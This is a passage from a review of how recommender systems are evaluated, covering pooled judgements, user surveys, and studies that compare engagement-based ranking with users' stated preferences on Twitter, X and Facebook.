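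The Oracle can lose to Popular because the hidden items come from what users have consumed. Popular picks the items they are most likely to have consumed, whereas the Oracle picks items whether or not the user has come across them.

Tian and Ekstrand consider the games version in the table their most realistic, because the games data came from an untrimmed log and this model fitted it best. But its result depends heavily on the metric, since the Oracle always won on precision and almost never on recall. The model with related tastes fitted the film data best, and the Oracle nearly always won under it. The Oracle also won at least 99% of the time in every version of the music data. Even the best model of the games data was a rough fit, and the simulated users never consumed anything they disliked. The simulation therefore proves that a log-based test can rank a popularity-based recommender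 above a perfect one, but not that this is common.

Statistical corrections help only partly. Some give more weight to responses that the old system was unlikely to collect, but as Tian and Ekstrand point out, a log contains no information about an item that the user never saw.

### Pooling and the MovieLens-32M extension

Researchers who test search engines commission the missing judgements. In the Cranfield method, they fix a collection of documents and a set of requests, then pay assessors to decide which documents are relevant to each request. Since assessors cannot read the whole collection, the researchers usually use *pooling*, in which they run many systems, take the top results from each, and have the assessors judge the combined list. The assessors therefore judge any document that at least one system ranked near the top, whether or not a past user had found it.

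Recommender researchers have generally considered pooling too expensive, because to learn whether people enjoy the films in a pool, they would have to show each person hundreds of hours of film. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) avoided this by asking people which films they wanted to watch, as if they were adding to a watchlist on a streaming service.

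The researchers recruited participants through a banner on MovieLens, a film-rating site, in late 2023. Of the 360 people who signed up, 57 finished, and the researchers kept the 51 who clearly had a profile on the site before the study. They added these participants' ratings to MovieLens-32M, a set of 32 million ratings from about 200,000 users, and ran 22 recommendation algorithms, ranging from a plain popularity list to neural networks. Each participant's pool contained at least the top 50 films from every algorithm, excluding films the participant had already rated.

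Participants saw one film at a time, with its poster, plot summary, cast, director and other basic facts. They answered three questions:

- How familiar are you with the film? Those who had seen it also rated it.
- How interested are you in watching it on a streaming service? The five answers ran from "not interested" to "extremely interested".
- If you have not seen it, what rating do you think you would give it?

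At the end, participants ranked the three films they most wanted to watch. The researchers also mixed in films that participants had already rated, to catch careless answers. They later regretted leaving these films in the final ranking, because some participants most wanted to rewatch one of them, and the study could not use those choices.

The study produced 31,236 usable judgements. Participants took 20.3 seconds per film on average, or nearly four hours each in total. Payments came to 9,079.54 Canadian dollars, or about 29 cents per usable judgement, including payments to people who dropped out.

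Smucker and Chamani then compared the pooled judgements with a conventional test, for which they hid a fifth of the same 51 people's old ratings. Both tests counted ratings of four stars or more and used nDCG over the top 100 films. The popularity list came 11th of 22 in the conventional test and 19th in the pooled one. The other algorithms moved by 2.2 places on average, and the top four kept their order. When the researchers favoured the less familiar films among those a participant was equally keen to watch, the popularity list came last.

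This is good evidence that the conventional test scored the popularity list too highly, though part of the fall may have another cause. Half the participants had rated at least 849 films. The researchers removed films each participant had already rated from the recommendations, so the popular films that remained may have been largely ones the participant had chosen not to watch. A newcomer with few ratings might find the same list much more useful.

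The stability at the top partly supports log-based testing, since a developer who wanted only the best of these 22 algorithms would have chosen the same one with either test. But in an earlier study by Rossetti and colleagues (2016), which Smucker and Chamani describe, 100 users judged the pooled recommendations of four algorithms, and the two methods led to different conclusions about which algorithms were better.

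For one algorithm, the choice of question mattered more than the choice of test. It did best at finding interesting films that participants had never heard of, but worst when the researchers counted interest in every film. Smucker and Chamani advise against optimising for unheard-of films alone, because participants expressed their preferences over familiar and unfamiliar films together. A service meant to help people discover obscure films could reasonably do so anyway.

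### Published accuracy and what users noticed

In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) asked whether recommenders with strong published accuracy also please users. They took four deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) from a public leaderboard for MovieLens 1M. They compared these with two older methods, ordinary collaborative filtering ("user-based filtering" in the table below) and SVD, which summarises each user and film as a short list of numbers and uses these lists to predict ratings.

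The researchers trained all six on recent ratings by active MovieLens users and surveyed 445 of those users. Each person saw four lists of 12 films, three from deep-learning models and one from an older method, and answered questions about each list on a five-point scale. The table gives the average answers.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Older | 3.28 | 3.50 | 2.76 |
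| NCF | Deep learning | 3.21 | 3.46 | 3.10 |
| User-based filtering | Older | 3.01 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| GLocal-K | Deep learning | 2.88 | 3.14 | 3.61 |
| SSE-PT | Deep learning | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.54 |
| BERT4Rec | Deep learning | 2.81 | 3.12 | 2.97 |

SVD scored highest for both accuracy and satisfaction, though not significantly higher than NCF. Sun and colleagues conclude that the deep-learning models did worse overall than the older methods. For satisfaction, that difference is mostly due to SVD, since user-based filtering scored almost the same as the three weaker deep-learning models.

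Users' answers also suggest why a list can disappoint them. Perceived accuracy, trustworthiness and transparency together accounted for about 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Lists that felt more unexpected tended to seem less transparent and less trustworthy. In written comments, many users asked for both accuracy and another quality, most often novelty. Conventional accuracy scores do not measure these other qualities.

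The study gives weaker evidence about log-based tests. Sun and colleagues kept the model settings that worked best on MovieLens 1M instead of tuning them to the new data, and they did not report how accurately the six models predicted hidden ratings in the new data. The models may have disappointed users because they were poorly tuned. If so, a log-based test on the new data might also have ranked them low. The results do show that a high leaderboard rank is a poor reason to expect a model to satisfy users elsewhere.

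### Judging on someone else's behalf

Taste in films is more personal than document relevance, so it is less clear that a hired assessor can judge it for someone else. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 16 users and 19 assessors.

Each user chose 15 films they had watched, rated them and wrote a sentence about each. Six recommenders each contributed their top three films to a pool for that user, who then said how much they liked each film. Three assessors read the user's 15 ratings and comments and tried to predict how much the user had said they liked each film in the pool.

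An assessor's answer matched the user's exactly in 32.9% of cases and came within one point on the five-point scale in 77.8%. When the researchers reduced the scale to "like" and "dislike", assessors were right 62% of the time. Users liked about half the films, so always guessing "like" would have been right about half the time. Averaging three assessors improved the results slightly. Lu and colleagues argue that this level of agreement is close to what hired assessors achieve in document search. Their figures support this, but assessors still made many errors on single films.

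The assessors did much better at ranking systems. Their labels put the six recommenders in the same order as the users' own labels did. Across repeated resamples of the data, the tau between the two orders averaged about 0.77, compared with 0.28 for a conventional test on the users' past ratings.

The comparison probably exaggerates the assessors' advantage. The conventional test used only 80 hidden ratings, five per user, so chance would have affected its ranking of the recommenders considerably. The assessors also labelled the same pool of films as the users, and the researchers counted every film outside the pool as disliked in both sets of labels, which would make the two resulting rankings more alike. Even so, the assessors' errors do not seem to have strongly favoured one recommender over another, which is what a system ranking requires.

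An assessor who can ask questions may do better. *VOGUE* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fashion dataset for which 20 participants formed ten pairs of a shopper and an assistant. Each pair discussed six shopping scenarios, such as finding outerwear for a visit to a farm, each with 12 items to choose from. Afterwards the shopper rated how likely they were to buy each item, and the assistant predicted the ratings.

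The average correlation between the two was 0.64, compared with 0.36 for individual assessors in the film study. The assistants predicted the exact rating 39.7% of the time, less often than the 44.3% achievable by always guessing the lowest rating. But their predictions were closer on average, with a mean error of 0.90 points, compared with 1.22 for always guessing the lowest rating. The low exact-match rate is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the assistants, since always guessing the same rating cannot show which item a shopper prefers.

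The two correlations are not strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues averaged over conversations that each had a specific purpose, and a shopper who needs something waterproof has already ruled out several items. The assistants may also have influenced the ratings they were predicting, because they had just recommended some of the items. The assistants' predictions improved over successive scenarios, which suggests that an assessor benefits from getting to know the user. That would reduce the savings from using outside assessors, since each would need time with every user whose tastes they judged.

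### Objections to commissioned judgements

The study had only 51 participants, compared with 200,000 users in the full MovieLens data, and they were unusually active, having rated 1,425 films each on average, against 191 for a random sample of 10,000 users. To see how much this mattered, Smucker and Chamani ran the conventional test on both groups. The two rankings of algorithms had a tau of 0.79, and most of the differences were in the lower half. Smucker and Chamani also argue that regular users are the right people to ask, because many others rate a few films and never return. That is reasonable for a service with a loyal audience, but not for one that mainly wants to keep newcomers. Recruiting more participants would help with the small sample. Logs already cover many people, but adding more users does not remove exposure bias, because each new user's log also lacks feedback on items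 that user was not shown.

A harder objection to answer is that wanting to watch a film is different from watching it. People may tell a researcher that they are interested in a demanding documentary and then put on a comedy. Smucker and Chamani found that ranking the algorithms by interest gave nearly the same order as ranking them by high ratings, with a tau of 0.96. However, most of those ratings were predictions that the same people made in the same sitting, so the agreement shows that their answers were consistent, not that they would have watched the films. A better check would record which of the films participants later watched and how they rated them. Log data at least record something people did, although it is disputed whether a click expresses a preference.

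Participants also judged unseen films from a poster and a summary, so a dull film with an attractive description could score well. Some said they would normally have watched a trailer first, and several found it hard to predict their own ratings. People choosing from a streaming menu have similar information, so the judgements are suitable for testing a watchlist, but less so for testing whether people will be glad they watched the films. To test that, a researcher could have participants watch a small sample from each system's list, though this would yield far fewer judgements.

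Pooling leaves a smaller version of the original problem. If a new algorithm recommends films that none of the 22 algorithms ranked highly, nobody has judged them, and the usual scoring gives them no credit. The pool also excludes films with fewer than ten ratings, because Smucker and Chamani removed these before running the algorithms. Having people judge randomly chosen items, as Cañamares and Castells did with songs, would avoid any dependence on existing systems, but most of the judgements would be of items that no system would recommend. Smucker and Chamani propose that many research groups contribute algorithms to a larger pool. Until such a pool exists, anyone who tests a new algorithm on the current data should check how many of its top films lack a judgement, and commission more judgements if the number is large.

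## The argument that behaviour reveals preference

When someone tells a researcher that she would watch a documentary and then puts on a comedy, the documentary is her stated preference, the one she reports when asked. The comedy is her revealed preference, the one an observer infers from what she does. An evaluator who uses clicks or watch time as ground truth trusts the comedy. The argument for doing so has four steps:

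- Users choose among options they understand.
- Their choices follow what they want at that moment.
- What they want at that moment is what they would endorse on reflection.
- Therefore, the more people engage with a system, the more value it gives them.

Few researchers state explicitly that behaviour reveals preference, but many methods depend on it. Said and colleagues point out that common ranking algorithms assume a few clicks show a user's true order of preference.

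### Reasons to trust behaviour

Logs are plentiful, and they include many people who would never answer a survey. Watching a film can take two hours, while telling a researcher that it looks interesting takes a second, so people have more reason to be careful when choosing a film than when answering a question about it. Survey respondents may also claim to want more serious news than they read, whereas hardly anyone scrolls through a feed to impress the analysts who read the logs.

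The best evidence for the argument comes from the platforms' own experiments. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to achieve it. They rank by engagement to increase retention, and it seems to work. Cunningham says that in experiments comparing feeds ranked by predicted engagement with chronological feeds, users with the ranked feeds consistently returned more over the long run. If clicks and replies had nothing to do with what people wanted, ranking by them should not have this effect.

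A chronological feed is a weak baseline, though, and another criterion might do better still. GPP's web article *What does focusing on engagement mean for the platforms* quotes Cunningham's further observation that measures of content quality have zero or negative correlation with engagement, yet showing people less low-quality content makes them return more. If so, users respond to something that engagement does not measure.

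Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) at the advertising company Criteo also favour live behaviour. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* treats randomised tests on live users as the gold standard because these tests record how people respond to the recommendations being evaluated. This avoids much of the exposure bias in old logs. But the tests measure whatever reward the company has chosen, such as clicks or sales, which may not match how users value the recommendations.

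### Cases that break the argument

Inferring preference from behaviour assumes that users understand their options, and a misleading headline undermines that assumption. Someone who clicks on "Doctors stunned by this kitchen spice" chooses the article she expects and gets a different one. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) models recommender systems whose users know only part of an item's value beforehand and choose using that rough estimate. The reader's click therefore reveals what she expected, and whether she reads to the end is better evidence about the article itself.

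Some recorded behaviour involves hardly any choice. When one video starts automatically after another, the system may record a view by someone who has left the room. Milli and colleagues note that watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

A feed that people use compulsively raises the harder question of whether they endorse what they want at the time. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry orders larger and larger bags because he finishes them, and he eats far more than he wants to.

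A defender of revealed preference could reply that the man gives up nothing by regretting what he ate, while his eating shows what he really likes. But buying small bags was also behaviour, and it meant giving up some Doritos. His actions in the shop and in the kitchen reveal different preferences, so we cannot decide which to count just by trusting behaviour.

The argument can fail even when nobody is misled or tempted. Suppose someone asks an assistant when a museum closes and gets 600 words on its history, with the closing time near the end. She skims the whole answer to find it. She preferred skimming to giving up, but she wasn't offered a short answer, so her choice doesn't reveal that she prefers a long one. An evaluator who uses reading time as a measure of preference would still score the long answer higher.

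Measuring value by engagement also undervalues short visits that solve the user's problem. If one version of an assistant fixes a broken spreadsheet formula in a single reply and another needs six rounds of questions, the worse version has the longer conversations. Engagement measures value only if a longer visit means the user is getting more of what she came for.

### Two selves sharing control

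Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when a platform's owners sincerely want to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. It counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's own. Four quantities describe a session:

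- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

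The reflective self wants 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more to her than the alternative. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p / (1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Her expected session length, T, and the session's expected value to her, S, are therefore:

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

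S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't visit, so both are zero. In the invented example below, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and only p changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
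| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the feed becomes harder to stop scrolling, a user's sessions double in length while their value to her falls to nothing. Then she suddenly quits. An analyst who treated session length as a sign of satisfaction would see steady improvement until she left.

Sessions can also grow longer because the feed has become more valuable to the user. If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.9 because the items hold her genuine interest for longer, she again views ten items, but the session is worth 10 to her. An evaluator who sees only session length cannot distinguish this feed from the one that is worth nothing.

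Moreishness does not always do harm, since more gripping items may also be better. Suppose that v equals 2 + p, so value rises with moreishness. The session's value then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. She views about six items when the session's value is highest, and more than fourteen when engagement is highest.

Engagement and value can diverge even when users have no impulsive self. Suppose p is zero for both short instructional videos with v = 6 and q = 0.5 and a drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. On average, users watch two of the videos and gain 10, or ten episodes of the series and gain 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content serves users worse than the best content available, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer with less value per item.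 They also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

A platform's owners could use the model to find out which kind of content they have. One way is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. Someone who wanted five items and viewed eight saw three extra, which implies a p of 0.75. The owners could also insert prompts to take a break. If many people leave as soon as a prompt appears, the feed was probably keeping them longer than they wanted.

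Counting visitors helps too. Suppose 100 people use the feed in the table, and their values of W are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. With p at zero, everyone visits and they view five items each, or 500 in total. With p at 0.75, half of them stay away because they have something better to do. The rest view eight items each, so average session length rises by 60%, but the total falls to 400.

Kleinberg and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and do not estimate p for any real service. The users in their model also know how much they will enjoy a visit on average, and form no habits. A person who opens an app without thinking would not fit the model, which assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit.

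### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan generalise from the pantry example to what they call an inversion problem, which arises whenever the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record. They compare it to sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. The crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how the temperature, pressure and salinity of water affect the speed of sound. Similarly, an evaluator needs a psychological model of how wants lead to clicks before she can infer wants from clicks. More click data helps her predict the next click but does not provide that model.

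Critics of this argument rely mainly on an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). The main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. Yet users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same pattern, perhaps because people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts, but the two features also differ in other ways. A laboratory version of the study, in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias, is therefore better evidence that automatic behaviour is responsible.

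An evaluator can start by comparing behaviours that are more and less automatic. Clicking takes less thought than reading an article to the end or writing a comment. If a type of post gets many clicks but few complete readings, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want from it. Giving more weight to the deliberate actions would reduce the error but not remove it, because even those are partly automatic. Estimating what people would choose with full deliberation requires an explicit model to extrapolate beyond the logged behaviour.

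A small survey can also show how the link between behaviour and preference varies by type of user and content. If 50-year-olds in the survey regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week but teenage athletes don't, the pantry's makers can apply that finding to similar customers who didn't take the survey.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan admit that nobody yet has formal techniques that combine psychology and machine learning in this way. They argue that a partial correction is still useful, and search engines are a good example. Eye-tracking studies showed that people stop reading a page of results early, so they click on results near the top even when a lower one is better. Developers used this finding to improve their ranking algorithms without knowing much else about what searchers were thinking.

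Under this proposal, someone must still decide which of a person's preferences count. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, but accept that in familiar situations an automatic response can be better than a considered one. For example, a listener who skips a song within a second may know exactly what she likes.

### Estimating a hidden value on Twitter

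Milli and colleagues applied a version of this idea, using a statistical model instead of a psychological one. To estimate V, an item's hidden value to the user (1 if she values it, 0 if not), they needed one behaviour with a known meaning, which they call an anchor. For Twitter notifications, they chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

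The rest follows from comparing how often people press the button after different actions. For users who took some action B:

P(V = 0 | B) = P(button | B) / P(button | B, V = 0)

People often click on a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. They may therefore press it more often on unwanted notifications they have clicked on than on unwanted notifications in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that they press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click on, but on only 2% of all unwanted notifications. If they press it on 1.4% of all the notifications they click on, then 35% of those were unwanted (1.4 / 4), and a click is a mildly good sign. Dividing by 2 instead would give 70% and wrongly make a click look like a bad sign.

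The researchers ran into this problem with three days of Twitter data. Their model started with a 0.5 chance that a notification was valued. The table shows that chance after one observed behaviour, for the final model and for a version that ignored how clicking or opening a notification affects use of the button.

| Behaviour | Ignoring the effect | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
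| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

In the final model, the same behaviour could also mean different things. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.906), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked (0.641).

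These probabilities depend on further assumptions, so 0.652 does not mean that users valued about two thirds of what they clicked on. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that nobody valued any of them. They also assumed that people valued half of the notifications the algorithm chose.

The evidence that the model works is also limited. The researchers checked that it put the behaviours in a sensible order, but they had revised the model after an earlier version failed this check. They list stronger tests for later work, such as whether the estimates predict users' survey answers, and whether more users complain or quit when a recommender uses the estimates.

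The choice of anchor matters most. People may press the "favourite" button because they value a tweet, but they also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is less ambiguous, though someone might press it because she gets too many notifications, not because that particular notification was bad.

### Stated preferences under the same scrutiny

Answering a survey is also behaviour, and the answer may not match what the person thinks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan apply the point to experts. A radiologist's recorded diagnosis can differ from her considered opinion, and some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Curated labels and raters' judgements have the same weakness.

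The usual complaint about surveys is that people's answers reflect their aspirations. A reader may ask for more foreign news because she would like to be the kind of person who reads it. This is a problem for anyone who equates survey answers with the reflective self, because her answer may be an idle wish rather than a considered preference. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether she will give anything up for foreign news, such as some of her usual stories.

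Forgetting causes other errors. At the end of a week, few people could say which of the hundred short videos they had seen were worth the time. Asking right after each video avoids this problem, but the viewer may still be in the mood that kept her watching. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, like the cooks who said they judged recipes by the photograph.

Non-response can distort survey results even if every answer is truthful. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 viewers, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are not. If 2% of the satisfied viewers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the company gets 16 satisfied answers and 20 dissatisfied ones. It concludes that 44% of its viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 80%. Surveying more viewers would not correct the error if the response rates stayed the same.

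Answers also change with the question. People will rank celebrity gossip differently if asked "Did you enjoy this?" rather than "Was this worth your time?", and in the MovieLens watchlist study one algorithm came first or last depending on which films the question covered. Said and colleagues object that researchers treat ratings as evenly spaced. A user who gives one item four stars and another three has said only that the first is better, not by how much, so averaging ratings assumes something the user never stated.

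Surveys can nevertheless capture information that logs miss. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey measure of how users perceive individual pieces of content, which predicted next-day return better than engagement did. The advantage was greatest for users with little history on the platform. In a 14-day test, a social media platform's retention, engagement and content quality improved when its ranking system included a model that predicted users' survey answers. However, next-day return is a short-term measure, and a bad habit can also bring people back.

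### Behaviours that hold up best

Most of the objections have little force against requests to see less of something. The user has usually seen enough of the item to judge it, so a misleading headline matters less. Making the request is deliberate and brings her no immediate reward, so temptation is an unlikely motive. The request also concerns the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. The main drawback is that few users make such requests, so the absence of one is weak evidence of approval. The requests can identify bad recommendations but are little help in determining which of the others are best.

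Whether users return over the long run is a better measure of a whole system than session length. A user deciding whether to come back next month knows what her earlier visits were like and does not yet have the next item in front of her. In the two-selves model, the reflective self alone makes this decision. With this measure, a short visit that solved a problem also counts in the system's favour, which it does not when session length is the measure.

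Whether a user returns is still a coarse measure. In the table above, the user keeps returning while the value of her sessions falls from 5 to 1, so the loss would show up in return rates only across many people with different alternatives. She may also return out of habit, because a notification prompted her, or because her friends use nothing else. The interval matters too, since someone who returns to an assistant after ten minutes may have found that its answer was wrong. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate utility from engagement with a statistical model of when events happen. Return over months is harder to explain by a passing impulse than return the next day, but it takes months to measure and cannot show which item brought the user back.

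The limits users set for themselves are a useful check on both engagement data and surveys. If more people switch on break reminders as a platform's sessions get longer, Kleinberg and colleagues would take this as a sign that the extra time is unwanted. These users are giving something up to see less, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint in a survey.

None of these behaviours helps much in evaluating an assistant on a task that people do once. Someone who uses an assistant to write a letter contesting a parking fine may never do so again, however good the letter was, so the evaluator has to ask her about it or find out whether the council cancelled the fine.

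## Experiments that rank the same content by engagement and by stated preference

The two-selves model explains how a feed could hold people's attention while serving them badly, but not how often this happens on a real service. To find out, a researcher needs to know which posts an engagement ranking favours and which of the same posts users want. Several teams have collected both kinds of data, mostly without the platforms' help, by asking volunteers to install software that records or rearranges their feeds.

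### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for the user, and covered the page so that she could not read them beforehand. The algorithm ranked tweets by how it predicted she would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts she followed. This chronological timeline reflects her own choice of accounts, so comparing the two shows what the algorithm adds.

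Each user then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether each one was political, what emotions its author expressed, what emotions the user felt on reading it, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The last answer is the user's stated preference. The table shows the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the answers vary.

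| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile towards opponents (0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). The researchers had preregistered these hypotheses. An LLM that labelled the same tweets gave similar results for partisanship, hostility and the tweet authors' emotions, so those findings do not depend only on how readers interpreted the tweet authors.

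Users very slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and those tweets made them a little happier (0.12 SD). If the answers followed a bell curve, users would prefer a tweet from the algorithm to a chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets from the algorithm, the figure would be only about 45%. Unless the algorithm also showed fewer political tweets, users must have liked its non-political tweets better than the chronological ones.

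In Twitter's own earlier randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly on politics. However, the evidence on time is less specific than the survey, because Twitter's tests covered the whole timeline and so can't show that the political tweets kept people there.

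The researchers then built a third timeline from the stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline.

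Most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce the views that people already hold. In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, stated preferences favoured more contact with friends of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, and not just automatically.

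The small pool of tweets may also explain part of this result. The timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so it could include few civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained few. The researchers also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more of their own side. It only reordered tweets that the user had rated equally, so the timeline matched stated preferences just as well. With only three possible answers there will usually be many ties, so an evaluator can use a second criterion to break them.

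The audit covered one platform at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, since people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them.

### Feeds that reflect people's values

Users can also state what they value in general, without rating individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of users of X (formerly Twitter) with those expressed in their feeds. According to passages quoted by the news site 404 Media, posts from the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the values in posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those stated values. Part of the reason is that when people reply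 to argue with a post that infuriates them, the algorithm shows them more posts like it.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose which values their feeds should promote. An LLM labelled how strongly each tweet expressed each value, and the researchers re-ranked the tweets accordingly. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement order.

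This is weaker evidence of a conflict than the negative correlation on X, because random errors in the LLM's labels would also push a correlation towards zero, but would not turn a positive correlation negative. Both studies also share the difficulty that people don't necessarily want to read posts that express their values. A person who cares about tradition, for example, may have no interest in tweets about it.

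*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used a budget to make people's stated preferences more exact. Americans aged 18 to 24 each had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. The study used the number of reactions as its measure of revealed preference. Participants then saw eight other posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from sources such as fact-checkers, science journals and reliable news outlets, and half from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones.

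The participants gave significantly more coins to the better sources, but did not engage with them significantly more. The final sample was only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in engagement. The researchers had also kept only people who engaged with low-quality content despite giving that kind of content no more than one coin. This probably exaggerates the result only a little, since it excluded just four of the 38 otherwise eligible people.

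The two tasks also differed in ways unrelated to what people value. Participants could react to any number of posts, good or bad, but a coin given to one post could not go to another. Only the reaction task had a time limit. A fairer test would have limited participants to ten reactions or let them award unlimited coins.

In the second part of the study, the same 20 people arranged posts from a pool of 15 into an ideal feed for an imaginary user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the total engagement they drew on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources first, and most found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, though people may favour a feed they have just made.

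These feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit showed users fewer tweets from the other political side. This may be because the Twitter users said what they wanted to read themselves, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what somebody else ought to see. People may be more willing to recommend balanced news to others than to choose it for themselves.

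Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them reasoned like a social media company and tried to keep the user on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but knew too little about the news sources to pick the reliable ones. A platform that relied on stated preferences would have the same problem with users who want accurate news but cannot recognise it.

### Toxic posts and what people would pay to avoid

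To test whether hostile content holds people's attention, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid it from some social media users. One of the team describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid hostile content from a randomly chosen group of them, meaning every post and comment that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

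Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. On Facebook, people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent about 9% less time a day and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three sites, an index combining time, clicks, reactions and posts fell by 0.054 SD. People made up some of the lost time on other social media, such as Reddit.

An evaluator who took engagement as ground truth would conclude that hiding toxic posts had made the three sites worse, and the move to Reddit might seem to confirm it. The researchers tested this interpretation in a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people, varying the toxicity of the posts each person saw and recording whether they clicked to open the comments. They then asked how much money each person would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People who find the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

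People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The effect on the payment they asked for was mixed, as some toxic posts lowered people's welfare and others did not. The result shows that more clicks on toxic content are poor evidence that people are better off, but it does not support the claim that such content always harms the people who engage with it.

In the field experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. This benefits their readers, but clicks and survey answers would not capture that benefit because both measure only how a feed affects its own user.

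### Weeks and months with a different ranking

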